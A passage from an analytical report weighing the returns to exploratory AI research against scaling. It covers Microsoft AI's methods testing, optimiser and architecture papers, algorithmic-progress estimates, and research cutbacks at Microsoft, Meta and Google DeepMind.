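The case for feedback is stronger when good text is scarce. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Xiong et al., 2026) reports that the method mainly helps a model of fixed size learn more from a fixed amount of text, including when it trains on the same text several times. Microsoft AI's training run used each mathematics text more than five times on average. If the company can't find more text of that quality, the extra passes that feedback requires may be a better use of compute than repeating the same text in the usual way.

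### Dion3

Dion3 is much less exploratory and much closer to what Microsoft AI already does. It is an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters after each batch of training text. The older standard, AdamW, adjusts each parameter separately, while Muon, which Microsoft AI adopted for MAI-Base-2, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters together.

Muon keeps a running average of recent adjustments to the matrix. This average usually pushes strongly in a few directions and weakly in many others. It can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the strengths and U and Vᵀ contain the directions. Muon drops Σ and uses UVᵀ, so the model moves equally far in every direction, including the weak ones. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) cites evidence that this doubles compute efficiency compared with AdamW.

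The catch is that finding UVᵀ takes 15 large matrix multiplications for every matrix at every step. If a square matrix becomes twice as wide and twice as high, AdamW has four times as much work to do and Muon has eight times as much. Training also spreads each matrix over many chips, and Muon needs the whole matrix in one place, so the chips have to exchange a lot of data. Amsel, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dion3*, attacked both costs with four changes that work together:

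- They rewrote the calculation so that most of it uses a small square matrix instead of the full rectangular one. The result is mathematically identical.
- They wrote software for Nvidia's chips that takes advantage of symmetry. In a symmetric matrix, the numbers above the diagonal repeat those below it, so the chip needs to calculate only half of them.
- They apply the expensive calculation to only some of the matrix's rows or columns at each step, and correct for the omission in later steps.
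- They combine many small exchanges between chips into a few large ones.

Only the third change alters what the model learns. The others give the same answer for less work, which makes them easy to adopt.

For a 7-billion-parameter language model on four chips, a Muon step took 26 times as long as an AdamW step. All four changes together reduced this to 4 times as long, and Amsel and colleagues report that the resulting models were as good as those trained with unmodified Muon, or slightly better. These times cover only the optimiser, not the processing of the training text, which usually takes much longer. If Muon took 10% of the total training time, for instance, the same improvement would shorten training by about 8%.

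Microsoft AI might gain less than that. Amsel's group explains that the Chinese company Moonshot could use ordinary Muon on a trillion-parameter model partly because the model consisted mostly of small experts, whose matrices take little compute to process. Microsoft's models also have many small experts. But Microsoft AI reported that it had to modify Muon to limit traffic between chips, which is one of the problems Dion3 solves.

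The paper came out at an unlucky time, on 13 August, the same month Microsoft AI began to train MAI-Base-2, and the lab joined the division in September. Still, this is the hardest of the three methods to reconcile with Langford's report that nobody would seriously consider his group's work. The division had just chosen Muon, the code for a faster version was public, and one of its inventors now worked there. Either the leaders weren't interested, or their engineers had already solved the problem well enough in their own way.

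### The gap in scale

All these experiments are tiny by a frontier company's standards. The table estimates training compute using the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. MAI-Base-1 is the pre-trained model that MAI-Thinking-1 is built on.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Compute (operations) | MAI-Base-1 used this many times as much |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full-Bandwidth Transformer, largest test by Xiong's group | 162 million | 128 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 50,000 |
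| Next-latent prediction, language test | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 7.8 × 10^20 | 8,000 |
| Full-Bandwidth Transformer, largest test by Wang's group | 1 billion | 400 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 2,600 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 34.7 billion | 30 trillion | 6.2 × 10^24 | 1 |

These figures count each token once. With the extra passes of the more compute-intensive schedule included, Wang's largest run used 3.6 × 10^21 operations, and the factor falls from 2,600 to about 1,700.

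Wang's group says it didn't have the resources to find out which form of feedback works best at large scale. It argues that bigger models should benefit more because they have more layers. That may be true, but its own results include one sign of a problem with scale, since the training schedule that was stable at 200 billion tokens failed at 400 billion. MAI-Base-1 trained on 75 times as many tokens as the run that failed. Before committing months of work to the feedback, a frontier developer would want to know that it stays stable over a run that long, and that it still works after reinforcement learning and in answers tens of thousands of tokens long. None of the tests covers these conditions.

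A first test on Microsoft AI's ladder would take little compute. Wang's largest run used about as much compute as the third or fourth rung, but on a single model size, so it doesn't show a trend. With the extra passes, the four smallest rungs would take up to 50% more compute than they do for an ordinary candidate, but the total would still be only a little over 0.1% of what MAI-Base-1 used. Feedback begins only after 75% of training, so if the engineers had kept copies of their baseline models from that point, they could start from those and run only the final quarter.

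The result would be informative because the published estimates fall on both sides of 1, the break-even point. If Microsoft AI got a figure near Xiong's 0.94, it could reasonably drop the idea or try the Hong Kong and Yale design instead. A result like Wang's 1.5 would justify a larger test. Next-latent prediction would need a different kind of trial, since its main appeal is speed and its loss is already known to be worse on a small model. To test Dion3, engineers could swap it in for the current optimiser, time a few hundred steps, and then check the loss on the ladder.

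The next stage would need much more compute and engineering work. Training a feedback model on the 66-layer rung, which has 22 billion active parameters, would take 6 or 7% as much compute as MAI-Base-1, or 2 to 3% if it started from a saved baseline. That is a lot for one idea, although Microsoft AI used more than ten times as much on the two large runs that compared its data mixtures. The engineers would also have to adapt the feedback to a model spread over thousands of chips and write a new version of the reinforcement learning software.

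## How do the returns to research compare with the returns to scale?

Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who led the 2020 study that made scaling laws famous, later co-founded Anthropic. In December 2026, both said that better methods had recently produced large improvements in its models that extra compute had not. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let a developer reach the same ability with less compute, has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Estimates of algorithmic progress also count a lot of work that Microsoft AI already does, so this supports Langford's claim that returns to research are "real and significant" less than it seems to.

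### Anthropic's compute

The public evidence for Kaplan's statement is mainly an upper limit on training compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. McCandlish clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Outside researchers estimate that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations. So some of the leading models of 2026 used at most about five times the compute of a model three years older.

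"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN says the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Anthropic also benefits from a reputation for efficiency. Still, the limit is probably accurate, because publishing it goes against the company's interests. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says McCandlish acknowledged a competitive disadvantage and supported a lower regulatory threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models.

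Pre-training Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 probably took fewer than 5 × 10^25 operations. A shortage of compute for the final training run is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of any gap between Microsoft's next model and Anthropic's.

The final run is also a small part of what a frontier company spends. If an Nvidia H100 chip costs two dollars an hour and runs at 40% of its advertised speed, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that spending goes to serving customers, but experiments use compute too, which helps explain why Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

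### Sixfold a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that, across the industry, the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year. Because tests that were hard for GPT-4 are too easy for its successors, the study combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It assumed that each score depends on the gap between the model's ability and the test's difficulty. Many of the models had taken some of the same tests, so all the models and tests could be placed on one scale. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on it, and GPT-5 at its high setting scores 2.65.

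They then assumed that

ability = k · ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the method. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but not in method, so the estimate uses three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four sizes in each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

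The estimate is very sensitive to k. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold using only Llama 2 and twentyfold using only Llama 3.1. Including statistical uncertainty widens the range to between a factor of 1, which means no progress, and a factor of 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better method helps equally at every scale, which they say they didn't have enough data to test.

In total, the ability of frontier models rose by 0.55 a year. By the central estimates, better methods account for slightly more than half of that and compute for the rest. Kaplan's "dominated" is a stronger claim, but Anthropic's compute figures make it plausible. With Ho's k, five times the compute adds 0.27 to a model's ability. GPT-5 was already 1.05 ahead of GPT-4 in 2025, so a fivefold increase would explain only about a quarter of that gap, and the leading Claude models of 2026 are better than GPT-5.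 (This is a rough check, because Ho's group didn't estimate k on models with large amounts of reinforcement learning.)

These are averages over several years, so they don't show what the next million dollars of research would bring. Companies increased their spending on chips and on researchers at the same time, and the researchers used the chips.

### What falling prices measure

Prices have fallen even faster. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for 0.04 cents.

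Roodman and Bye estimate that this decline is six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute, so cheaper chips probably explain only a small part of it. But research isn't the only other cause. A company can also lower its prices by accepting a smaller profit or a loss, or by training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. The measured decline also depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

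The price figures are the weakest evidence about the returns to research, since they don't separate the effect of new methods from other causes of falling prices. They are more useful for judging how quickly a model loses its commercial value. The price of a given level of ability falls by about 66% per quarter when that level is new, and by 32% per quarter two years later.

### Better methods or better data?

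In Ho's formula, b includes everything that isn't compute, and better training text is a large part of it. For this reason, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. The essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) makes the point more strongly. Frontier companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and example answers for the abilities the companies want to improve. The essay puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge, which supply such data, at around a billion dollars each.

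Langford treats such work as part of scaling, whereas Ho counts gains from better data as algorithmic progress. The sixfold estimate therefore can't support Langford's case unless someone separates out the gains that Langford would count as scaling.

Many small refinements could also produce the whole sixfold gain. Nineteen improvements of 10% each would be enough if they multiplied together. Microsoft AI built its hill-climbing system to find and check improvements of that size. Four months after announcing MAI-Thinking-1, it reported an efficiency gain for MAI-Base-2 that was at least as large as Ho's figure for a whole year. Some of that gain came from catching up, because a late entrant can adopt methods that others have already tested. Even so, if most progress consists of small steps, the evidence for returns to research favours Microsoft AI's approach at least as much as Langford's.

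Reinforcement learning for reasoning is the best recent example on Langford's side. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Across three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, scores on the same index rose from 130 to 140 with almost no change in loss (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

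Microsoft AI's ladder uses pre-training loss as its measure. On that measure, reinforcement learning, the most valuable new method of the past few years, would have had an efficiency gain of about 1, which means no gain. Microsoft AI has a separate process for improving reinforcement learning, but it built that process after other companies had shown that the method worked.

The effect on the whole field was large. Ho's group found that the growth in frontier ability almost doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. A 10% refinement would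 not produce a change that large. But much of the benefit came from scaling the method up once it worked, so a company that only explored would have missed most of it.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Some new methods help little on small models and a great deal on large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain Ho's earlier estimate that training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component of a small modern transformer at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. The separate improvements over the older design multiply to a factor of 21.7, but combining them gave only 7.9.

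Gundlach's group then trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the compute that developers used in 2017, the extrapolated advantage is about 77 times. For most of the later refinements, the advantage did not grow with scale in this way.

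Continuing the extrapolation to 2023, Gundlach's group could account for a total gain of 3,360 times:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Replacing LSTMs with transformers | 352 |
| Balancing model size and training text better, as the Chinchilla study recommended | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the analysis | about 2.6 |

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of what MAI-Thinking-1 uses for each token, so the large factors depend on a long extrapolation. The total also leaves out better data, because the available estimates were too uncertain, and covers only the period before reasoning models. Small steps may well have mattered more since 2023 than before.

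If the result is roughly right, though, one new design, the transformer, contributed more than a hundred times as much as all the small refinements combined. That is the strongest quantitative argument for exploratory research. It also supports scaling, because most of the transformer's advantage appeared only because companies kept buying more compute. Gundlach's group concludes that algorithmic progress has helped rich developers more than poor ones.

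But finding the transformer did not require much compute. The models in the 2017 paper that introduced it were trained on one machine with eight chips. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes an earlier version of Gundlach's results, in which the transformer was already six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations. A modern chip can do that many in a few seconds. A scaling ladder like Microsoft AI's would have shown a large advantage at the smallest scale and a larger one at each step up.

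Other innovations are harder to spot. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past innovations and found that developers could have discovered about half of them under a strict compute limit, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) adds that advances that depend on compute have often brought the biggest improvements. A researcher with a small budget can therefore find many useful innovations but will miss some of the important ones, as will a company that rejects every idea without an early advantage.

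Methods that need scale also make it hard to divide the credit between research and scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the efficiency gain looks like 3.3 times. But if the company had used the 2026 methods with only 10^25 operations, the gain would have been 2.5 times. The rest came from using the new methods at a larger scale.

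Algorithmic progress can also be underestimated. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that the work engineers do to keep chips busy as clusters grow is invisible from outside. A company that keeps utilisation at the same level while training a much larger model seems to have made no algorithmic progress, even if its engineers invented a lot to do it.

### Langford's sum

Langford asks how much it would be worth to halve the cost of training and running models when the industry's investments are approaching a trillion dollars. Companies have already spent much of that money on data centres, so a more efficient method would not save them the full $500 billion. It would let them do twice as much with the same machines, which in pre-training would cut the reducible loss by roughly a tenth.

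Langford bases the halving on ByteDance's experiments. The Full-Bandwidth Transformer saves much less, needing about a third fewer tokens than a standard model by its developers' own figures. Its extra training passes limit the reduction in total training compute to 15% at best, and the model costs no less to run than a standard one.

A bold idea can still be worth testing when it will probably fail. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on compute, an idea would save half of that if it worked, and a convincing test costs $100 million. Success would save $5 billion. The test pays for itself on average if the chance of success is more than

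$100 million / $5 billion = 2%

With a 10% chance of success, the expected saving is $500 million, five times the cost of the test. These sums are realistic for a company like Anthropic, whose bill for a single quarter is about that large.

The threshold rises quickly if the saving is smaller. Suppose half of the $10 billion goes on training and half on running models. A method that cut training costs by 15% but raised running costs by 2% would save $650 million, so a $100 million test would need a chance of success above 15%.

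However, a first test would cost far less than $100 million. At the chip price assumed above, the compute to try the Full-Bandwidth Transformer on the four smallest rungs of Microsoft AI's ladder would cost roughly $10,000 to $20,000, and the compute for the 66-layer test would cost about $1 million. Engineers' salaries could easily exceed both, but the total would still be tiny compared with even the smaller saving.

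The calculation also ignores the company's other ideas. Suppose it has 100 ideas, each with a 2% chance of halving its costs. Testing all of them at $100 million each would cost $10 billion. If two worked, the first would save $5 billion but the second only $2.5 billion, because it would halve only the costs that remained. The company would lose $2.5 billion, even though each test looked like a fair bet on its own. Gundlach's result suggests that the savings could overlap even more than this.

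A cheap first test greatly reduces the cost. If a million-dollar trial let through both of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, about 12 ideas would go on to the large test, and the whole programme would cost $1.3 billion. This saving is the main economic argument for a scaling ladder, and it applies to exploratory ideas as much as to small refinements. The argument fails for methods whose benefits appear only at scale, because the cheap test would reject them.

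By Roodman and Bye's figures, delaying a new model for three months to change its design would also cut the price a company could get for the same ability to about a third. That is a good reason not to put an untested method into the next model, but a much weaker reason not to test the method separately, unless the test needs the same chips or the same few engineers.

Competitors can also copy what works. OpenAI's reasoning models put it ahead for a while, but according to nostalgebraist, Anthropic later got the same acceleration and then overtook it. An inventor may therefore keep the advantage for only a year or so, and $5 billion overstates the return if rivals soon cut their costs and prices too. The ease of copying gives Microsoft a reason to let others pay for the failures. But its own employees had already done and published the early work in this case, and Microsoft still had to test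 whether the methods held up at scale. A rival would have to pay for the same test or wait for Microsoft's result to leak.

Together, these costs justify being selective and testing in stages, but not refusing a first test to an idea that has promising results on small models.

### The argument over scaling

People who favour scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back at chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built human knowledge into their programs, which helped for a time. But general methods that could use more compute, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better.

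In the essay, Sutton warns against programming in what people think they know, but he doesn't argue against new methods. None of Langford's three methods contains hand-written knowledge about language or mathematics. Feedback between tokens, for example, is a very general method that lets a model build on its own earlier computation. Sutton himself criticizes today's language models because they learn mostly from human text rather than from their own experience. His lesson explains why a method should work well with more compute, but it doesn't address who should look for new methods.

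Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, made a more practical case about two years before the dispute. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Microsoft CTO Kevin Scott on How Far Scaling Laws Will Extend*, he said Microsoft had been late to modern AI because it spread its money over too many projects, perhaps to avoid hurting clever people's feelings, and that it should have recognised sooner that "scale is what matters". He argued that no company can afford to bet on ten projects at once when the cost of each grows exponentially.

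Langford made a similar complaint about scattered effort at Microsoft Research. Scott is right that even Microsoft can't build ten frontier models on ten different designs. But a company can test a design without building a frontier model. Ten trials, each using 7% of MAI-Base-1's compute, would together use 70% of the compute of one run of that size. Scott's argument supports choosing a single design for each large model, but it has little bearing on how many designs to try beforehand.

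Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, argued for the opposite emphasis in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He divided AI's recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025. He thought the field was now returning to research, with much bigger computers. He said pre-training would run out of text, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models could do. He also thought companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest, which is Langford's explanation too. Sutskever has a stake in this, since his company has much less compute than OpenAI or Google.

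Progress over the past year has weakened the case that pre-training was nearly exhausted. Radar Digital reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025. Scores on tests of ability have not accelerated as much. Outsiders can't tell how much of the faster fall in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods. If new methods were responsible, Sutskever was right about the importance of research but wrong to expect the discoveries to come from outside pre-training.

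Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* defends scaling, stating that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress", though it also calls algorithms and data crucial. Suleyman takes a similar position with his slogan that intelligence is a function of compute. A sensible version of this position, which fits all the evidence above, is that more compute makes good methods more valuable and makes it possible to run the experiments that find them. On that view, a company with a great deal of compute should want more new ideas to try, so this version of the position does not support the attitude that Langford reports.

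### Are AI systems making exploration cheaper?

AI systems now do a growing share of the experimental work, which could change the balance between the returns to research and the returns to scale. AP (2026) reported METR's assessment that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast in the autumn of 2026 as a year earlier. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) quotes METR's view that most of the acceleration probably came from Anthropic's use of AI in its research. By Anthropic's own measure, which Patel also cites, Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

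Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the speed-up, that Anthropic was getting the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI. Both explanations could be true. *My picture of the present in AI* separately estimates that AI tools made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and about 1.6 times as fast a few months later. That is substantial, but on its own it wouldn't double the speed of a whole company.

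Patel expects much more. He argues that AI research suits AI systems better than mathematics does, because a company only needs to know whether a change works, not why. He thinks persistent trial and error, combined with ideas from neighbouring fields, should find a lot that people have missed. He cites a researcher he knows who says people could have invented the transformer two years earlier with ideas already available.

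If Patel is right, the first gains will go to companies that work like Microsoft AI. Its ladder gives every proposed change a clear score, and AI systems are best at problems with clear scores. AI systems have shown less ability to choose an unusual direction and stay with it through poor early results, but they can help when a person has chosen one. A first test on the ladder mostly takes engineers' time, so agents that do the work in days remove one of the main practical excuses for not trying something unusual.

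Agents aren't free, however. Patel cites OpenAI's report that, by the end of August, each researcher in the top tenth by usage used more than $7,000 of AI coding help a day, which would come to about $1.75 million per researcher over a working year. Agents also don't reduce the compute needed for the later tests, since training a model with 20 billion active parameters takes the same compute whether a person or an agent wrote the code. As agents produce more candidates that pass the small tests, more of them will compete for the same chips in the large tests.

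## Do Microsoft and other frontier companies still fund open-ended research?

Small first tests only help if somebody is free to propose unusual ideas and has chips to try them on. A company that funds open-ended research should employ people to do it, give them compute, let them choose their problems and publish, and sometimes use what they find. Meeting only one of these criteria isn't enough. For example, researchers with complete freedom but no chips can't test a new way of training a language model.

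| Test | What would count | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | People whose work no product plan requires | Staff lists, job cuts and departures, but rarely totals |
| Compute | A dependable share for those people | Very little, apart from leaks and the size of published experiments |
| Freedom | Researchers choose their own problems | Testimony, much of it from people who left |
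| Publication | New methods appear in papers | Every paper, but nothing that the company holds back |
| Route to product | The company's own models use its researchers' ideas | Technical reports, where companies still publish them |

Publication counts are the easiest evidence of open-ended research to observe, but they are probably also the easiest to misread, because a drop in papers can mean less research or more secrecy. *Microsoft research chief on the importance of self-disruption* (Albergotti, 2025) describes new AI research as increasingly secret. Researchers' public accounts are also skewed toward complaints, because those who get the chips they ask for seldom write blog posts about it.

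Papers give some evidence of how much compute researchers use. The largest Full-Bandwidth Transformer run that Langford's colleagues did would have cost about $5,000 at the price assumed earlier, two dollars an hour for an H100. They ran many other experiments, so their total bill was higher. But $5,000 is a tiny sum for the central experiment of a paper about large language models, and it fits Langford's description of compute as "an often-severe bottleneck".

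### Microsoft's research budget

Microsoft spent $35.6 billion on research and development in the year to June 2026, 9% more than the year before, according to its *Annual Report 10-K* (2026). Revenue grew twice as fast, so research and development spending fell from about 11.5% to 10.7% of revenue.

Neither number is much use for judging open-ended research. The total combines salaries at Microsoft Research with all product development, including the cost of training AI models, and part of the increase came from write-downs in the Xbox business. If Microsoft Research cost $1 billion a year (1,000 people at $1 million each, including equipment), Microsoft could have closed it and still reported a 6% increase.

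The staff figures have the same problem. Microsoft counts 77,000 of its 223,000 employees under "product research and development", and AI Frontiers, which had about 50 people, made up less than 0.1% of that group. In the same filing, Microsoft promises to keep supporting fundamental research but does not say how much it will spend.

### What remains at Microsoft Research

Microsoft Research still has a wide network of labs. Its website lists regional labs in Redmond, New York, New England, Montreal, Cambridge, India, the Asia-Pacific region and Africa, as well as groups for health and for AI in science. It also opened a lab in Singapore in 2025. It marked that lab's first anniversary in *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026), two weeks after announcing the transfer of AI Frontiers.

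Much of Microsoft's research looks open-ended. In a review of 2025, Microsoft Research described projects on new materials, protein structure and speech tools for languages with little written text. It also develops Aurora, a model of weather and other Earth systems, according to AI Engineer's *Microsoft Research*. Elsewhere in the company, Microsoft has spent about two decades on an unusual kind of quantum computer, a project that a company seeking only safe returns would have dropped long ago. Albergotti reported in December 2025 that Microsoft had reached the final stage of a US defence agency's programme for judging whether such machines can work at scale.

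In *We advance science and technology to benefit humanity*, Microsoft Research promises researchers the autonomy to work on what they consider most important, and reports that it shares nearly all of its results. This is recruitment copy, and it still names Peter Lee as president, so it doesn't show how much freedom his successor allows.

Most of these projects have little to do with the dispute with Langford, which is about new ways to build language models. The best evidence on that question comes from Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing, where researchers published several new designs between 2023 and 2025. RetNet replaces attention with a mechanism that needs less memory. BitNet restricts most of a model's parameters to −1, 0 or 1, so storing and multiplying them takes much less memory and computation. The Differential Transformer calculates two attention patterns and subtracts one from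 the other to remove noise. All three change what a model computes, so they count as exploratory research in the strict sense, and they show that AI Frontiers was not the only group at Microsoft doing it.

The weak point is the transfer of research into Microsoft's own large models. The ideas that MAI-Thinking-1 borrowed came mainly from Google, Nvidia and DeepSeek, not from Microsoft Research. There may be good technical reasons for that, but a company with one of the world's largest industrial research organisations would normally expect at least one of the model's main parts to be based on its own ideas.

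Agent software has had more success reaching products. AI Engineer reports that AutoGen, from AI Frontiers, is now maintained by its community, and that its developers direct new projects to Microsoft Agent Framework, a product that builds on AutoGen. AutoGen went from research code to the basis of a product in about two years. Langford's complaint that his research had "no path to real use" is therefore much more convincing for model design than for Microsoft research in general.

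### New leaders, buyouts and job cuts

In March 2026, Lee handed Microsoft Research to Igor Tsyganskiy, previously the company's chief information security officer, and became president of a new organisation called Microsoft Science. Lee said the new job would reduce his management duties and leave more time for technical work, GeekWire reported. Lee had been a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University for more than two decades before joining the industry. Tsyganskiy's career has been in engineering and security, so the handover may look like a turn from science towards products.

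That may be right, but one appointment is weak evidence for it. The best-known event of Tsyganskiy's first six months was the transfer of AI Frontiers, and Langford doesn't say whether Tsyganskiy proposed it, agreed to it or opposed it.

Lee's departure from Microsoft in October is even weaker evidence. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft's departing science president plans to join Mercedes F1 team*, reports that Lee would advise the Formula 1 team on AI, probably on a one-year contract. Lee, who raced karts as a child, was delighted. Herrera mentions no quarrel over research, but places the move among several executive departures as Microsoft concentrates on AI for business customers and the cloud. Still, Lee was the executive most closely identified with Microsoft's research, and he left seven months after he stopped running it.

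Microsoft also tried to reduce its workforce three times in 2026. In April it offered voluntary retirement to about 7% of its US staff, or 8,750 people, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026). Eligibility depended partly on years of service, so the offer probably reached many senior researchers at Microsoft Research, which was almost 35 years old. Microsoft (2026) reported with its July results that the programme cost less than expected. That month the company cut 4,800 jobs, the vast majority of them in Xbox and gaming (Endicott, 2026, *Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs, says AI is changing how work gets done*). In October it offered buyouts to about a quarter of its workforce (CBS News, *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 workers as it pours money into AI*).

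The offers were so broad that some researchers were almost certainly eligible, but that doesn't show that Microsoft wanted fewer researchers. A buyout can still damage a lab out of proportion to the number of people who leave, because those who accept are often the ones who can most easily find another job.

Microsoft Research went through a worse upheaval in 2014, when Microsoft cut 18,000 jobs and closed the research lab in Silicon Valley. The leaders of Microsoft Research explained the closure to angry academics in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*, writing that every part of the company had to take part in the reductions. In 2026, Microsoft instead moved AI Frontiers and its staff into a larger division. That is better for the staff, though Langford's account suggests that it may be no better for some of their projects.

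### Meta

Most of the evidence about the other companies comes from 2025 and early 2026. These companies reorganise often, so some of it may be out of date.

Meta is the clearest case of a company shrinking a fundamental research lab. It founded the lab, FAIR, in 2013 under Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. For a decade FAIR ran much like a university department. Its researchers published freely and created PyTorch, the software most AI researchers now use to build models.

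In 2025 Meta put FAIR inside a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, under Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI. In an August memo Wang called FAIR an "innovation engine" whose ideas would go into the large models built by another group, TBD Lab. Wang was promising FAIR a better route from research to product than Langford was ever offered. Two months later Meta cut about 600 jobs across the division, including some at FAIR, but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would make decisions faster.

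Yuandong Tian, a research director at FAIR, was among the researchers who lost their jobs. He had co-written the 2024 paper on Coconut, a method that lets a language model reason by feeding its last hidden state back in as its next input, without first choosing a word. The method is closely related to the Full-Bandwidth Transformer. So the cuts affected people working on new methods for language models as well as those in fields that weren't essential to Meta's products.

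LeCun announced in November 2025 that he would leave Meta to start a company. His disagreement with Meta was more fundamental than Langford's with Microsoft, because LeCun doesn't believe that language models of any design will lead to human-level intelligence. He wants to build systems that learn how the physical world works, largely from video. A company can reasonably choose not to base its main product on that view, but it is harder to explain why Meta also cut researchers who were trying to improve the kind of model it was building.

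Meta's FAIR lab continued after the cuts with fewer people. It now has closer formal ties to product teams, which helps research that suits the next model but probably hinders research that might matter in ten years.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has tightened its rules on publication but still runs a large research programme not immediately connected to its chatbot. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that researchers had to wait six months before publishing generative AI papers the company considered strategic, and that approval had become much harder to get. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017 and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it, so Google has more reason than most companies to regret sharing its research.

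These rules make the publication test unreliable for Google DeepMind. If its researchers publish fewer new designs for language models, outsiders can't tell whether they have found fewer or are waiting for permission.

Google DeepMind's scientific work is easier to judge. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, won Demis Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The company began that project years before anyone knew whether it would succeed or earn money. It has since built AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and several weather models.

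AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows that research can be turned into products. It uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests each version automatically and builds on the best ones. The company reported that the system had found a better way to schedule jobs in its data centres, recovering 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. It said the system had also sped up one part of Gemini's training software by 23%, which cut total training time by about 1%, a saving that could fund a lot of research at Google's scale.

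Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company divides its effort about equally between scaling and innovation, and that he expects to need both. Outsiders can't check the split, and he didn't define innovation. Still, his stated policy is very different from what Langford attributes to Microsoft AI's leaders.

### OpenAI

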